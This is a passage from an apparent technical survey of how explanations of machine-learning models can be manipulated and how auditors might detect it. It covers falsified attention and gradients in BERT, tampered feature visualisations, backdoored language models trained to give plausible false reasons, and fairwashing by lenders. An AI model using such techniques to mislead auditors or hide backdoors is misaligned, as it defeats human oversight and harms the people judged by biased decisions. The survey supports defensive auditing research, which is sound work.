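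They chose four tasks in which the hidden words carry information that the rest of the text lacks. The first is to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies, where gender words help because most surgeons in the data are men. The second is to identify a person's gender, which the researchers had assigned using only the pronouns. In the third, each film review comes with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the attack hides the entire review. The fourth is to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school accepted the student, and the attack hides the student's rank and percentile. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model from 2018.

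| Task | Accuracy without the hidden words | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, manipulated | Attention on hidden words, original | Attention, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | under 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.8% | under 0.001% |
| Film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 59.0% | under 0.001% |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.2% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |

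The first column shows that the model still uses what the explanation hides, which remained an open question for many of the image attacks. Without pronouns, BERT identifies 72.8 per cent of genders correctly, so a network that identifies 99.9 per cent must be using the pronouns, even if they receive very little attention.

The information still reaches the output in two ways despite the low weights. Layers below the attention can copy it from a pronoun into the vectors of neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word. After training, they set the pronouns' weights to zero, and the network still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. A network without such layers can lengthen the pronoun's vector instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much to the sum as a weight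 of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

The manipulation reduced performance more in smaller networks. On the film reviews, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.0 per cent. In a translation task, reducing the attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 1.1 per cent lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 20.6.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether people believe the false explanations, which the studies of image backdoors did not do. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions of the surgeon-or-physician network with the original attention weights and 50 with manipulated ones. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions with the original weights and none of those with the manipulated weights. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from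 1 to 4. The original network scored 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. The sample was tiny, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

### Gradients of text models

Simple gradients work for text too, with the gradient taken with respect to each word's vector. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, falsified them by adding a second, smaller network g to a finished classifier:

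f′(x) = f(x) + g(x).

They trained g to give every class the same score, so it hardly affects the prediction, but to have steep gradients for words they chose. Viering and colleagues' fine saw worked on the same principle. The merged network has the size and format of a standard larger version of BERT, so a victim can load it with ordinary software. Its predictions matched the original's for 99 per cent of film reviews and 98 per cent of sentence pairs in a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

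In one experiment, g had steep gradients for the first word of the text. The table shows how often the first word ranked highest before and after the attack.

| Task | Simple gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8% → 100% | 8% → 98% | 2% → 3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1% → 98% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 3% |
| Question answering | 1% → 49% | 0% → 63% | 6% → 6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 6% → 97% | 6% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

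The attack also misled a technique that deletes the lowest-ranked words as long as the prediction stays the same. In the film reviews, words such as "the" and "of" rose from 22 to 62 per cent of the remaining words when g targeted them. In the biographies, targeting the same kind of words lowered the relevance of gender pronouns from 15 per cent above that of an average word to 56 per cent below it.

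The attack largely failed against integrated gradients. Because g has almost the same output everywhere, its upward and downward slopes should mostly cancel along the path from the reference input to the real one. But when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest under integrated gradients for 48 per cent of the film reviews, though for only 6 per cent of the sentence pairs. Anders and colleagues had also manipulated integrated gradients on images by fine-tuning the whole network.

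Both text studies used BERT or recurrent networks, which are much smaller than the language models in use in 2026. Their results show that these attacks are possible, but not how hard they would be on a current model. The recent experiments on language models described below concern explanations that the models write, and the recent fine-tuning attacks on explanations of a model's parts were on image networks.

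### Pictures of what a neuron detects

Feature visualisation explains a part of the model rather than a decision. To find out what a neuron detects, the software starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation:

q ← q + ε · ∇f(q),

where q describes the image, f is the activation and ε the step size. If the result looks like feathers, the neuron presumably detects feathers. An auditor could use such pictures to look for neurons that respond to something the model should ignore.

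The images along this path are synthetic and lie far from the data manifold, so an attacker can change how the neuron responds to them without affecting its response to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding components to the network, one of which classifies each input as a photograph or a synthetic image. The manipulated neuron copies the original feather neuron for photographs and a different neuron, such as one for doughnuts, for synthetic images. This builds the scaffolding of Slack and colleagues into the network itself. The attack changed the pictures for every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

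A second construction needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive unless an activation is higher than any that photographs produce, as it usually is during feature visualisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 neurons nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

Anyone who inspects the architecture can find such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore changed only the existing weights. They fine-tuned the network so that, between the starting noise and a target picture q*, the neuron's activation has the shape of a smooth hill:

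f(q) = C − (γ/2) · ‖q* − q‖².

The gradient of this function is γ·(q* − q), which points at the target from everywhere on the hill. Each step covers a fraction ε·γ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is one tenth, 35 per cent remains after 10 steps and half a per cent after 50. A second term in the loss keeps the layer's activations on real photographs close to their original values. The proof that the search reaches the target covers only this plain version of the search. In practice, most people also shift and rotate the image at random during the search, so Bareeva and colleagues tested that separately.

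An attack on a ResNet-50 made the neuron for wolf spiders produce a picture resembling a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The model's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from other images perfectly. The picture had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the target image. Its CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69.

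Their case study is closer to a real audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, and deliberately labelled assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualised the original model's activation direction for assault rifles would see a rifle, and could then discover that this direction counts towards "no weapon". After the attack, the visualisation shows a penguin. The visualisation's similarity to the target picture rose from 0.60 to 0.88, while the detector still recognised 98.0 per cent of other weapons, down from 99.3. So fine-tuning can falsify at least one kind of explanation in a vision transformer, but this doesn't show that it would work for saliency maps.

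An auditor could instead look at the real photographs that activate a neuron most. Of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle direction, about 91 were the same after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the spider neuron, about 72 were the same. But Bareeva and colleagues designed the attack to preserve activations on photographs, and they cite earlier work by Nanfack and colleagues in which fine-tuning also changed which photographs ranked highest.

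Feature visualisation can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks process the synthetic pictures it produces largely along different paths from photographs of the same class. They also proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

### Models that explain themselves through examples

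Some researchers build networks whose reasoning people can supposedly follow without a separate explanation method. A prototype-based network stores typical image parts, called prototypes, and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. Its explanation might be that part of the image resembles a stored photograph of a black wing.

The network stores each prototype as a vector of internal activations, and the picture in the explanation is the image part that produced this vector. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) exploited the fact that different pictures can produce similar vectors. They took ProtoViT, a prototype-based vision transformer that they had trained to recognise 200 bird species, and replaced each stored vector with the most similar one from photographs of cars. They then adjusted the network's last layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs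 of bird species that the classifier doesn't cover. The table shows the accuracy for three versions of ProtoViT, each using a different transformer.

| Transformer | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one example, the most important reason for recognising a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

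The network does compare the bird with the stored headlight vector, so this explanation isn't false in the way that a manipulated heatmap is. But people expect "similar" to mean visually similar, and the network's similarity score does not guarantee that. An auditor would notice the cars at once, but probably not prototypes from other birds, which look like reasonable explanations. Pictures that look right are therefore weak evidence that the network compares images the way a person would.

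This attack needs a network that replaces its prototypes with vectors from real images during training. PIP-Net, another prototype-based network, doesn't do this, so Baniecki and Biecek gave it a backdoor instead. They used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, with four possible triggers placed in any corner of the image. In the explanation-preserving version, a trigger changes the diagnosis but the network highlights the same prototypes. PIP-Net shows evidence for each class, so a doctor can check why the diagnosis was not "benign". The attacker therefore has to control the explanations for both classes. On skin lesions, with a ResNet-18 in PIP-Net, the attack changed the diagnosis for 88 per cent of images with a trigger, and accuracy fell from 86.3 to 84.3 per cent. With a ResNet-50, it changed the diagnosis for 82 per cent, and accuracy fell from 87.3 to 82.5 per cent.

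Concept bottleneck models may be harder to manipulate. They first predict named properties, such as "black wing", and then use these to predict the class. Because people have labelled the properties in the training images, an auditor can compare each prediction with the image. Baniecki and Biecek argue that this rules out prototype substitution and makes backdoors easier to find, but they didn't test this. They expect attacks to be more feasible when software generates the concepts and labels.

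### Which training records matter

Influence functions explain a model through its training data. They estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if training gave more weight to a particular training record:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

L(z) and L(t) are the losses on the training record and the test example, and the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. Every part of the formula depends on the parameters, so changing the parameters can change the influence scores.

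Some proposals would pay data vendors according to these scores, which would give a vendor and whoever trains the model a motive to collude. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) kept the training data and the calculation the same and searched for nearby model parameters that would rank one chosen record first. Their models were linear classifiers applied to image features from a pretrained ResNet50. They tried 50 records per dataset. With an accuracy loss of at most three percentage points, the attack moved 64 per cent of the chosen records to first place on CIFAR10, 88 per cent on photographs of pets and 74 per cent on Caltech-101, which contains images of everyday objects. Without the limit on accuracy loss, the rates were between 85 and 94 per cent.

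A simpler attack multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression by the same number greater than 1. Every score keeps its sign, so the decisions stay the same, but the probabilities become more extreme. Suppose the model correctly classifies a record and gives the right class a probability of 0.73. The size of the record's loss gradient is proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises the probability to 0.993 and reduces that factor to 0.007. For a misclassified record whose right class has a probability of 0.27, the factor rises from 0.73 to 0.993. The attack therefore makes the gradients of misclassified records larger relative to those of correctly classified ones. Makrut also changed probabilities without changing decisions.

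This matters because some methods use influence scores to make models fairer, by giving training records new weights and training a second model. On the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS data, using the scaled model's scores made the second model less fair. The difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions grew by up to 16 percentage points, while the second model's accuracy stayed similar. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the first model's parameters minimise the training loss, as the formula assumes, since a scaled model's parameters generally wouldn't.

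They also proved that the attack can't always succeed. For any k, they can construct a dataset with a record that no logistic regression model ranks in the top k. Their experiments cover only linear models. For deep networks, influence functions can be poor approximations even without an attack, so it would be harder to say what a manipulated score misrepresents.

### Explanations that a language model writes

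A lender that must state its reasons for refusing an application could have a language model both make the decision and write the reasons. A gradient is calculated from the model's parameters by a formula, but the model generates a written explanation word by word, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the cause of the decision. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, cite evidence from 2023 that such explanations can be fluent and plausible without reflecting the actual cause. This ordinary unfaithfulness requires no attacker, whereas deliberate manipulation means that someone has trained the model to write misleading explanations.

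Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, studied the first case. They gave Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, backdoors that changed its predictions, but did not train it to explain those predictions in any particular way. In one version, adding the word "random" to a film review made the model call it positive. They then had the model complete a sentence that began with its prediction, such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". They did this five times for each of 100 ordinary reviews and 100 with the trigger.

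In about 17 per cent of the cases with a trigger, the explanation gave the trigger as the reason. For example, one explanation was that the review was positive because it contained "##", the trigger in that case. Most of the other explanations offered no insight into the decision. GPT-4o rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. When the trigger was "random", explanations for ordinary reviews averaged 4.48 for relevance and 4.06 for coherence, while those for reviews with the trigger averaged 2.01 and 1.90.

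Low ratings are unsurprising when a model has to defend a verdict that the review contradicts. The ratings measure whether an explanation is convincing, not whether it is true. "Positive because of the word 'random'" sounds absurd, but it is the only accurate explanation of the prediction. The difference between explanations of ordinary and triggered reviews is still useful for detection. Given examples of both kinds, GPT-4o told them apart with 97.5 per cent accuracy.

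Liu and Zou built a cheaper test for someone who can only query the model and doesn't know the trigger. They ask for a label and a short reason, and measure how much of the reason comes from the input:

drift = 1 − max(G₁, G₂).

G₁ is the share of meaningful words in the reason that also occur in the input. G₂ is the similarity between the reason and the closest clause of the input, with more weight on rare words. Suppose a review calls a film slow and bleak. If the model gives "slow, bleak pacing" as its reason, two of the three words come from the review, so the drift is at most 0.33. If it gives "joyful and uplifting", the drift is 1. The test flags inputs whose drift exceeds a threshold, chosen so that it flags about 5 per cent of a set of 256 harmless inputs.

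They tested it on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models with 7 billion parameters each, using four kinds of trigger and five datasets, which cover film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), questions sorted by type (TREC), toxic comments (Jigsaw) and news topics (AG News). Without the test, at least 98.7 per cent of the inputs with a trigger received the attacker's label. The table shows how many still received it without being flagged.

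| Data | Qwen2.5, undetected | Mistral, undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (both datasets) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Question types | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| News topics | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The test flagged at most 3.7 per cent of harmless inputs. It clearly failed only on news topics with Qwen2.5, where it missed half of the inputs containing a trigger designed to blend into the text. It caught almost all such inputs with Mistral.

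These attackers had manipulated only the labels. Liu and Zou then trained Qwen2.5 on news articles so that, when a trigger was present, it gave the attacker's label and a reason that appeared to come from the article. The test now missed 69 to 92 per cent of the attacks, even with a looser threshold that flagged 10 per cent of harmless inputs.

For this case, Liu and Zou added a second stage, which checks whether the quoted evidence matches the prediction. The model must quote the exact phrases that support its label, then classify the quotes alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article. If the quotes support the label "sports", the model should label them "sports" on their own and may label the article differently without them. With this stage, 46 to 63 per cent of the attacks still got through at the same threshold. When they accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of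 harmless inputs, the range was 43 to 51 per cent. One weakness is that the manipulated model classifies its own evidence, and a quote may contain the trigger.

A model can also be trained to show normal reasoning before a wrong answer, as Zeng, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate in *MirageBackdoor* (2026).

### Which results depend on the method

Every kind of explanation covered here is vulnerable because it depends on something that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as the split between attention weights and vector lengths or a neuron's response to noise.

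Larger networks also seem easier to manipulate without losing accuracy. BERT could be trained to place almost no attention on a whole film review with almost no loss of accuracy, while smaller networks could not. When Bareeva and colleagues replaced the picture for one neuron in 16 versions of the same small-image classifier, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy and the widest lost 2 to 5. Among the bird classifiers, the smallest lost the most. Size may also explain why Heo and colleagues could swap two explanations in VGG19, which has more than 140 million parameters, but not in DenseNet121, which has about 8 million. They suspected instead that more complex models resist the swap.

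A particular manipulated model, by contrast, often fools only some methods. Wang and colleagues expected their attack to have no effect on LIME and SHAP. They left open whether a single model could fool every kind of analysis, and advised auditors to use methods that differ as much as possible. The other results are even narrower, since prototype substitution works only on networks that take their prototypes from real images, and the influence attacks have been tested only on linear models.

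Written explanations differ most from the other kinds. The theorem of Anders and colleagues doesn't apply to them, and neither does their defence, because there is no gradient to project onto the data manifold. Written explanations may also be much easier to poison than saliency maps. A language model that must explain its decisions may learn from examples that contain explanations, so an attacker who supplies training data can include false ones.

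## Can anyone tell that a model's explanations have been manipulated?

Manipulation can sometimes be detected, but no general test exists. Noppel knows of no in-depth work on detecting these manipulations, and of only one method designed to repair a manipulated model. A regulator that has the model's weights and some trustworthy data can run its own tests and even change the model, but one that can only send applications to the lender's server has to look for contradictions in the answers.

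### Checking explanations against the model

A regulator with the model's weights can check whether the features an explanation ranks highly matter to the model, as Heo and colleagues did with their pixel-removal test. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) ran a similar test on networks they had manipulated in the same way, by training the gradients to highlight the top left corner of every image. The manipulation did not reduce accuracy. But when they erased the pixels that gradient-based explanations ranked lowest, the manipulated networks did much worse than ordinary ones, presumably because some of those pixels mattered.

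For two of their datasets, they also knew roughly where the relevant pixels were. One contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits as distractions. The other contained chest X-rays, and they had added a faint patch of noise to every image of healthy lungs. The network relied entirely on the patch, since its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero when they put the patch on the pneumonia images instead. The table shows how well the highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the relevant ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The FullGrad method combines the input gradient with the contributions of the network's bias terms.

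| Method | Digits, ordinary | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

On the digits, a regulator could have noticed the manipulation by comparing FullGrad with simple gradients. On the X-rays, only FullGrad had found the patch, and it missed the patch after an attack that targeted only the input gradients. Comparing methods can also raise false alarms. FullGrad and Grad-CAM disagreed about the X-ray network that nobody had tampered with, too.

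A regulator can average the explanations from several methods instead of comparing them. Baniecki and Biecek describe an image that was altered to falsify one method's explanation, which changed the average of three other methods much less. Averaging is less useful against a manipulated model, because the attacker can include several methods in the training loss, as Noppel and colleagues did with three.

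An attacker who expects a pixel-removal test could train the network to respond to images with missing pixels in a way that supports the false explanation, much as scaffolding does with artificial loan applications. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues tested such an attacker.

Methods for finding ordinary backdoors look for unusual weights, unusual activations or classes that are suspiciously easy to reach. Noppel expects similar techniques to work against manipulated explanations but treats this as an open question. Neural Cleanse, one of the methods for finding ordinary backdoors, had already failed to detect the prediction-preserving backdoors of Fang and Choromanska.

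### Does further training remove the false explanations?

A bank that buys a model could try to remove false explanations by training it further on the bank's own data. Fine-pruning, an established defence against ordinary backdoors, alternates such training with removing neurons. According to Noppel, nobody knows whether fine-pruning works against manipulated explanations. Pruning depends on a few neurons reacting strongly to the trigger, and a model with manipulated explanations may have no such neurons.

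The example of the two incomes suggests that training alone may be slow. Suppose the lender's model is 3·x₂ + c·(x₁ − x₂), the correct score is 3·x₂, and the two incomes differ by 0.01. The average squared error is then

(0.01·c)² = 0.0001·c²,

and its slope with respect to c is 0.0002·c. With a step size of 0.1, each training step reduces c by only 0.002 per cent, so halving it takes about 35,000 steps. If the incomes always match, the error is zero for every c, and training never changes it. The property that makes the manipulation cheap for the attacker, its small effect on accuracy, also gives ordinary training little reason to undo it.

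Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, may help. Among models that fit the data equally well, it favours the one with the smallest weights. For two matching incomes, these are (1.5, 1.5), which is also the result of projecting the gradient onto the data manifold. In the bank's credit model, weight decay would shrink the huge weights for income and taxes that hid the role of gender. In a deep network, however, small weights do not lead as directly to gradients that reflect what the model relies on, and only experiments can show how much of a manipulation would remain.

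### Replacing batch normalisation

The one repair method that Noppel lists comes from Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. It changes the batch normalisation layers, which many convolutional networks use to keep activations in a steady range. For each activation map, such a layer computes

γ · (z − μ̂)/σ̂ + β,

where z is an activation, μ̂ and σ̂ are an average and a standard deviation stored during training, and γ and β are learned parameters. Kadir and colleagues replace this with

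(z − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ come from the batch of images that the network is currently processing. The new layer has no learned parameters, so the repair requires no training.

They chose these layers after comparing 36 attacked networks with the originals. When the attack could change γ and β, the network's other weights stayed closer to their original values than when γ and β were fixed or the layers were absent. They concluded that γ and β store part of the attack.

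They tested the repair on Noppel and colleagues' explanation-aware backdoors, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Before the repair, the models assigned every image with a trigger to the attacker's class. The table shows how many they still assigned to that class afterwards, and their accuracy on images with the trigger.

| Data and attack | Simple gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
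|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dual | 4% / 75% | 1% / 84% | 1% / 85% |
| CIFAR-10, explanation-preserving | 3% / 41% | 0% / 83% | 1% / 89% |
| Traffic signs, dual | 0% / 95% | 0% / 95% | 0% / 94% |
| Traffic signs, explanation-preserving | 57% / 25% | 0% / 95% | 0% / 95% |

The repair worked very well for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. It also restored most explanations after the prediction-preserving attack. On CIFAR-10, the average squared distance from the original network's Grad-CAM heatmaps fell from 0.33 to 0.05, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 91 per cent.

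The repair was much less reliable for backdoors that targeted simple gradients. After the prediction-preserving attack on the traffic sign network, the repair reduced accuracy on images with the trigger from 80 to 10 per cent. In one version of the explanation-preserving attack, it made the explanations worse, raising their structural dissimilarity from 0.20 to 0.41, where 0.5 means no similarity. Kadir and colleagues blame the general instability of gradient explanations.

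Because the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch, the result for one image depends on the other images in that batch. Kadir and colleagues recommend batches of more than five images, although the repair also worked fairly well on single images. A lender using this repair would have to explain why an applicant's score changes with the other applications in the batch.

An attacker who expects this repair could leave γ and β alone and hide the backdoor in the other weights. When Kadir and colleagues tried this, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped from 91.3 to 11.5 per cent, where guessing would score 10. They also attacked a network with the replacement layers already in place, to try to make the backdoor survive the repair. Its accuracy was about 12 per cent with the original layers and 47 per cent with the replacements. They conclude that an ordinary accuracy test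 would expose such attacks.

That conclusion may be premature. Developers often fine-tune networks with the normalisation layers frozen without losing all accuracy, so these attempts may have failed for technical reasons that a more careful attacker could fix. Noppel also considers it an open question whether the repair withstands an attacker who anticipates it. The attacker could also supply a network without batch normalisation layers, which most transformers lack. The backdoors worked without these layers too, and the repair would have nothing to replace.

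### Adapting a model so that its explanations hold

Bhalla and colleagues' method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), adapts a suspect model until erasing the irrelevant part of an image no longer affects its output. The part of the image that remains is the explanation.

For each image x, the method looks for a mask m that is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the pixels to erase. It paints the erased pixels in a uniform colour, which gives a simplified image x_m. Two steps alternate:

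1. Adjust the masks to minimise ‖m‖ + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖, so that they keep as few pixels as possible without changing the output.
2. Adjust the model to minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖ + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖, so that it responds to the simplified image as it does to the full one, while still matching the original model f₀.

The masks start by keeping everything and gradually shrink. Since the method never uses the input gradient as an explanation, falsifying that gradient should have little effect on it.

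The results mostly confirm this. On the digits, the overlap with the relevant pixels was 0.46 when the method started from an ordinary network and 0.45 when it started from a manipulated one. On the X-rays, the overlap was 0.82 with an ordinary network and 0.63 with a manipulated one. All four methods in the earlier table scored practically zero there. The adapted networks made the same predictions as the manipulated ones on 97 to 100 per cent of the images.

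The explanation describes the adapted model, so a regulator would have to require the lender to use that model for its decisions. The method also needs the original model and its training data, though a small trial on the digits suggests that a smaller set of separate, unlabelled images may be enough to replace the training data. With 95 per cent of the pixels erased, accuracy was 96.6 per cent after tuning on the full training set of 8,835 images and 93.7 per cent after tuning on 1,500 of the unlabelled images.

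The supporting theorem assumes that the relevant features contain no redundant information, which the two matching incomes violate. The smallest mask would keep one of them and erase the other, and nothing in the data determines which. The same problem arises when a lender's model can infer gender from other columns. The experiments used only image networks and an attack that was not designed to defeat DiET.

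### When the regulator can only ask questions

A lender that keeps its model on its own server can prevent all of these tests. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this situation to a nightclub where the bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them an acceptable reason, such as their shoes.

Their argument generously assumes that every decision comes with an explanation, that the explanation is true of the applicant who receives it, and that it fits the decision. An honest explanation also has to work as a general rule. If the lender refuses a loan "because your income is below 30,000", it must refuse everyone with an income below 30,000. An applicant can check the first three conditions but not the last, because she sees only her own case.

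The lender can exploit this by making the biased decision first, then inventing a model that ignores gender and gives the same decision for that applicant. Such models are easy to find because, whichever decision the lender made, half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore gender would give the same one for that applicant. The applicant therefore can't detect the deception from a single explanation.

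Le Merrer and Trédan give a simple procedure for decision trees. Suppose a lender's tree first checks the applicant's gender, then grants loans to all men, and to women only if they earn at least 30,000. When a woman who earns 25,000 asks why she was refused, the lender deletes the gender check and keeps the branch she went down, which leaves a tree that checks only income.

She can tell that her explanation is false if she meets a man who earns 25,000 and has a loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they differ only in forbidden features and receive different decisions. One such pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, and every model that uses one has at least one such pair. But the regulator would have to try every possible application to prove that a model has none.

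Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard the pairs are to find on the German Credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks with about 77 per cent accuracy and treated four features as forbidden. They then replaced each of 50 applicants' forbidden feature values with those of each of the other 49, and counted how often the decision changed. If a replacement changes the decision with probability p, the chance of finding no pair in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a regulator can calculate how many attempts it needs.

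| Forbidden features exchanged | Decisions that changed | Attempts for 99% confidence | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The values shown here follow from the rates that Le Merrer and Trédan measured, but they give the larger numbers as those for 99 per cent confidence and swap the figures for employment and age. The test therefore needs somewhat fewer queries than they suggest. A lender could still limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends hundreds of similar applications.

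These networks learned from ordinary data, and nobody designed them to discriminate. A model that decides mainly by gender would be much easier to catch. Comparing the decisions for one man and one woman with otherwise identical applications would expose the gender-only rule that Slack and colleagues used. This test misses indirect discrimination altogether, because a model that infers gender from other columns gives the same decision to two applicants who match on those columns.

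Explanations given as rules make the search easier, because any man who earns less than 30,000 and was given a loan contradicts the woman's explanation, whatever his other details. Applicants could find such cases by comparing their letters. Relevance scores don't allow this, because the fact that income contributed 40 per cent to one refusal implies nothing about anyone else's loan.

### A fairer stand-in

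A regulator may ask a lender to explain its whole model instead of single decisions. One way to do this is to train a simple, readable model on the complicated model's decisions. A dishonest lender can train the simple model to be fairer than the one it actually uses.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a tool for this called LaundryML. Its explanations are rule lists, short chains of "if … then …" statements, and it looks for lists that minimise

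(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K.

The error is the share of people for whom the rule list and the real model disagree, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A larger β makes the list look fairer but match the real model's decisions less closely. The tool generates 50 lists per setting, and the lender picks the most convenient one.

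Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who complain about the decisions made about them and demand an explanation. On census data, the real model's unfairness in this group was 0.13. The best rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the real model on 90.8 per cent of the people. On records of criminal defendants, the real model's unfairness was 0.17 and the rule list's was 0.080, but the two agreed on only 74.8 per cent of the people. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature of the real census model and the least important feature of the rule list.

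Explaining each decision separately was even easier, because each rule list then had to match only one decision. The tool was run on 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and for whom similar cases in the data showed some unfairness. It found a matching rule list with no measured unfairness for every one of them.

The rule lists matched the real model slightly less well on people outside the group of complainants, which might have offered a way to detect them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can generalise to people outside the group and carry over to other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. They proposed measuring the risk instead, by calculating how widely unfairness varies among all the simple models that closely match the real one. If the range is wide, the lender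 can choose from many explanations that make the model look fairer than it is.

### Where the stand-in makes its mistakes

A year later, *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, presented a detection method that compares the mistakes a simple model makes for different groups.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the lender's model grants 60 to the men and 40 to the women. An honest simple model and a fairwashed one both agree with it on 180 of the 200 applicants:

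| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted by the lender's model | 60 | 40 |
| Loans granted by the honest simple model | 58 | 42 |
| Loans granted by the fairwashed model | 50 | 50 |
| Honest model: real grants it reproduces | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Honest model: real refusals it turns into grants | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Fairwashed model: real grants it reproduces | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
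| Fairwashed model: real refusals it turns into grants | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The honest and fairwashed models both have an agreement rate of 90 per cent, so that rate can't distinguish them. But the honest model makes the same kinds of mistakes for men and women, while the fairwashed model mistakenly denies loans to men and grants them to women. It has to do this to make the approval rates equal.

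The honest model understates the unfairness as well. If a simple model reproduces a share T of the grants and wrongly grants a share F of the refusals, and these shares are the same for both groups, then

apparent gap = (T − F) · real gap.

Here the gap appears to be (0.9 − 0.1) · 20 = 16 percentage points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some understatement of this kind is unavoidable when the real model is unfair and the simple model is imperfect. A regulator therefore can't treat every explanation that looks fairer than the real model as fraud.

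The FRAUD-Detect method calculates the pattern of agreements and mistakes for each group, then measures how much the two patterns differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the simple model's answers, so the lender doesn't have to reveal its real model. The divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between honest and fairwashed explanations.

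Unlike most of the defences, this one has been tested against an attacker who knows about it. When Shamsabadi and colleagues trained simple models to look fair while keeping the divergence low, the models still showed gaps of more than 10 percentage points between the groups. That prevents a lender from appearing perfectly fair, but a lender with a real gap of 20 points could still benefit from showing a gap of 11.

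The method also requires a single explanation that covers many people. If the lender invents a new model to explain each decision, every explanation matches the one decision it covers, so there are no mistakes to compare.

### Proving how an explanation was made

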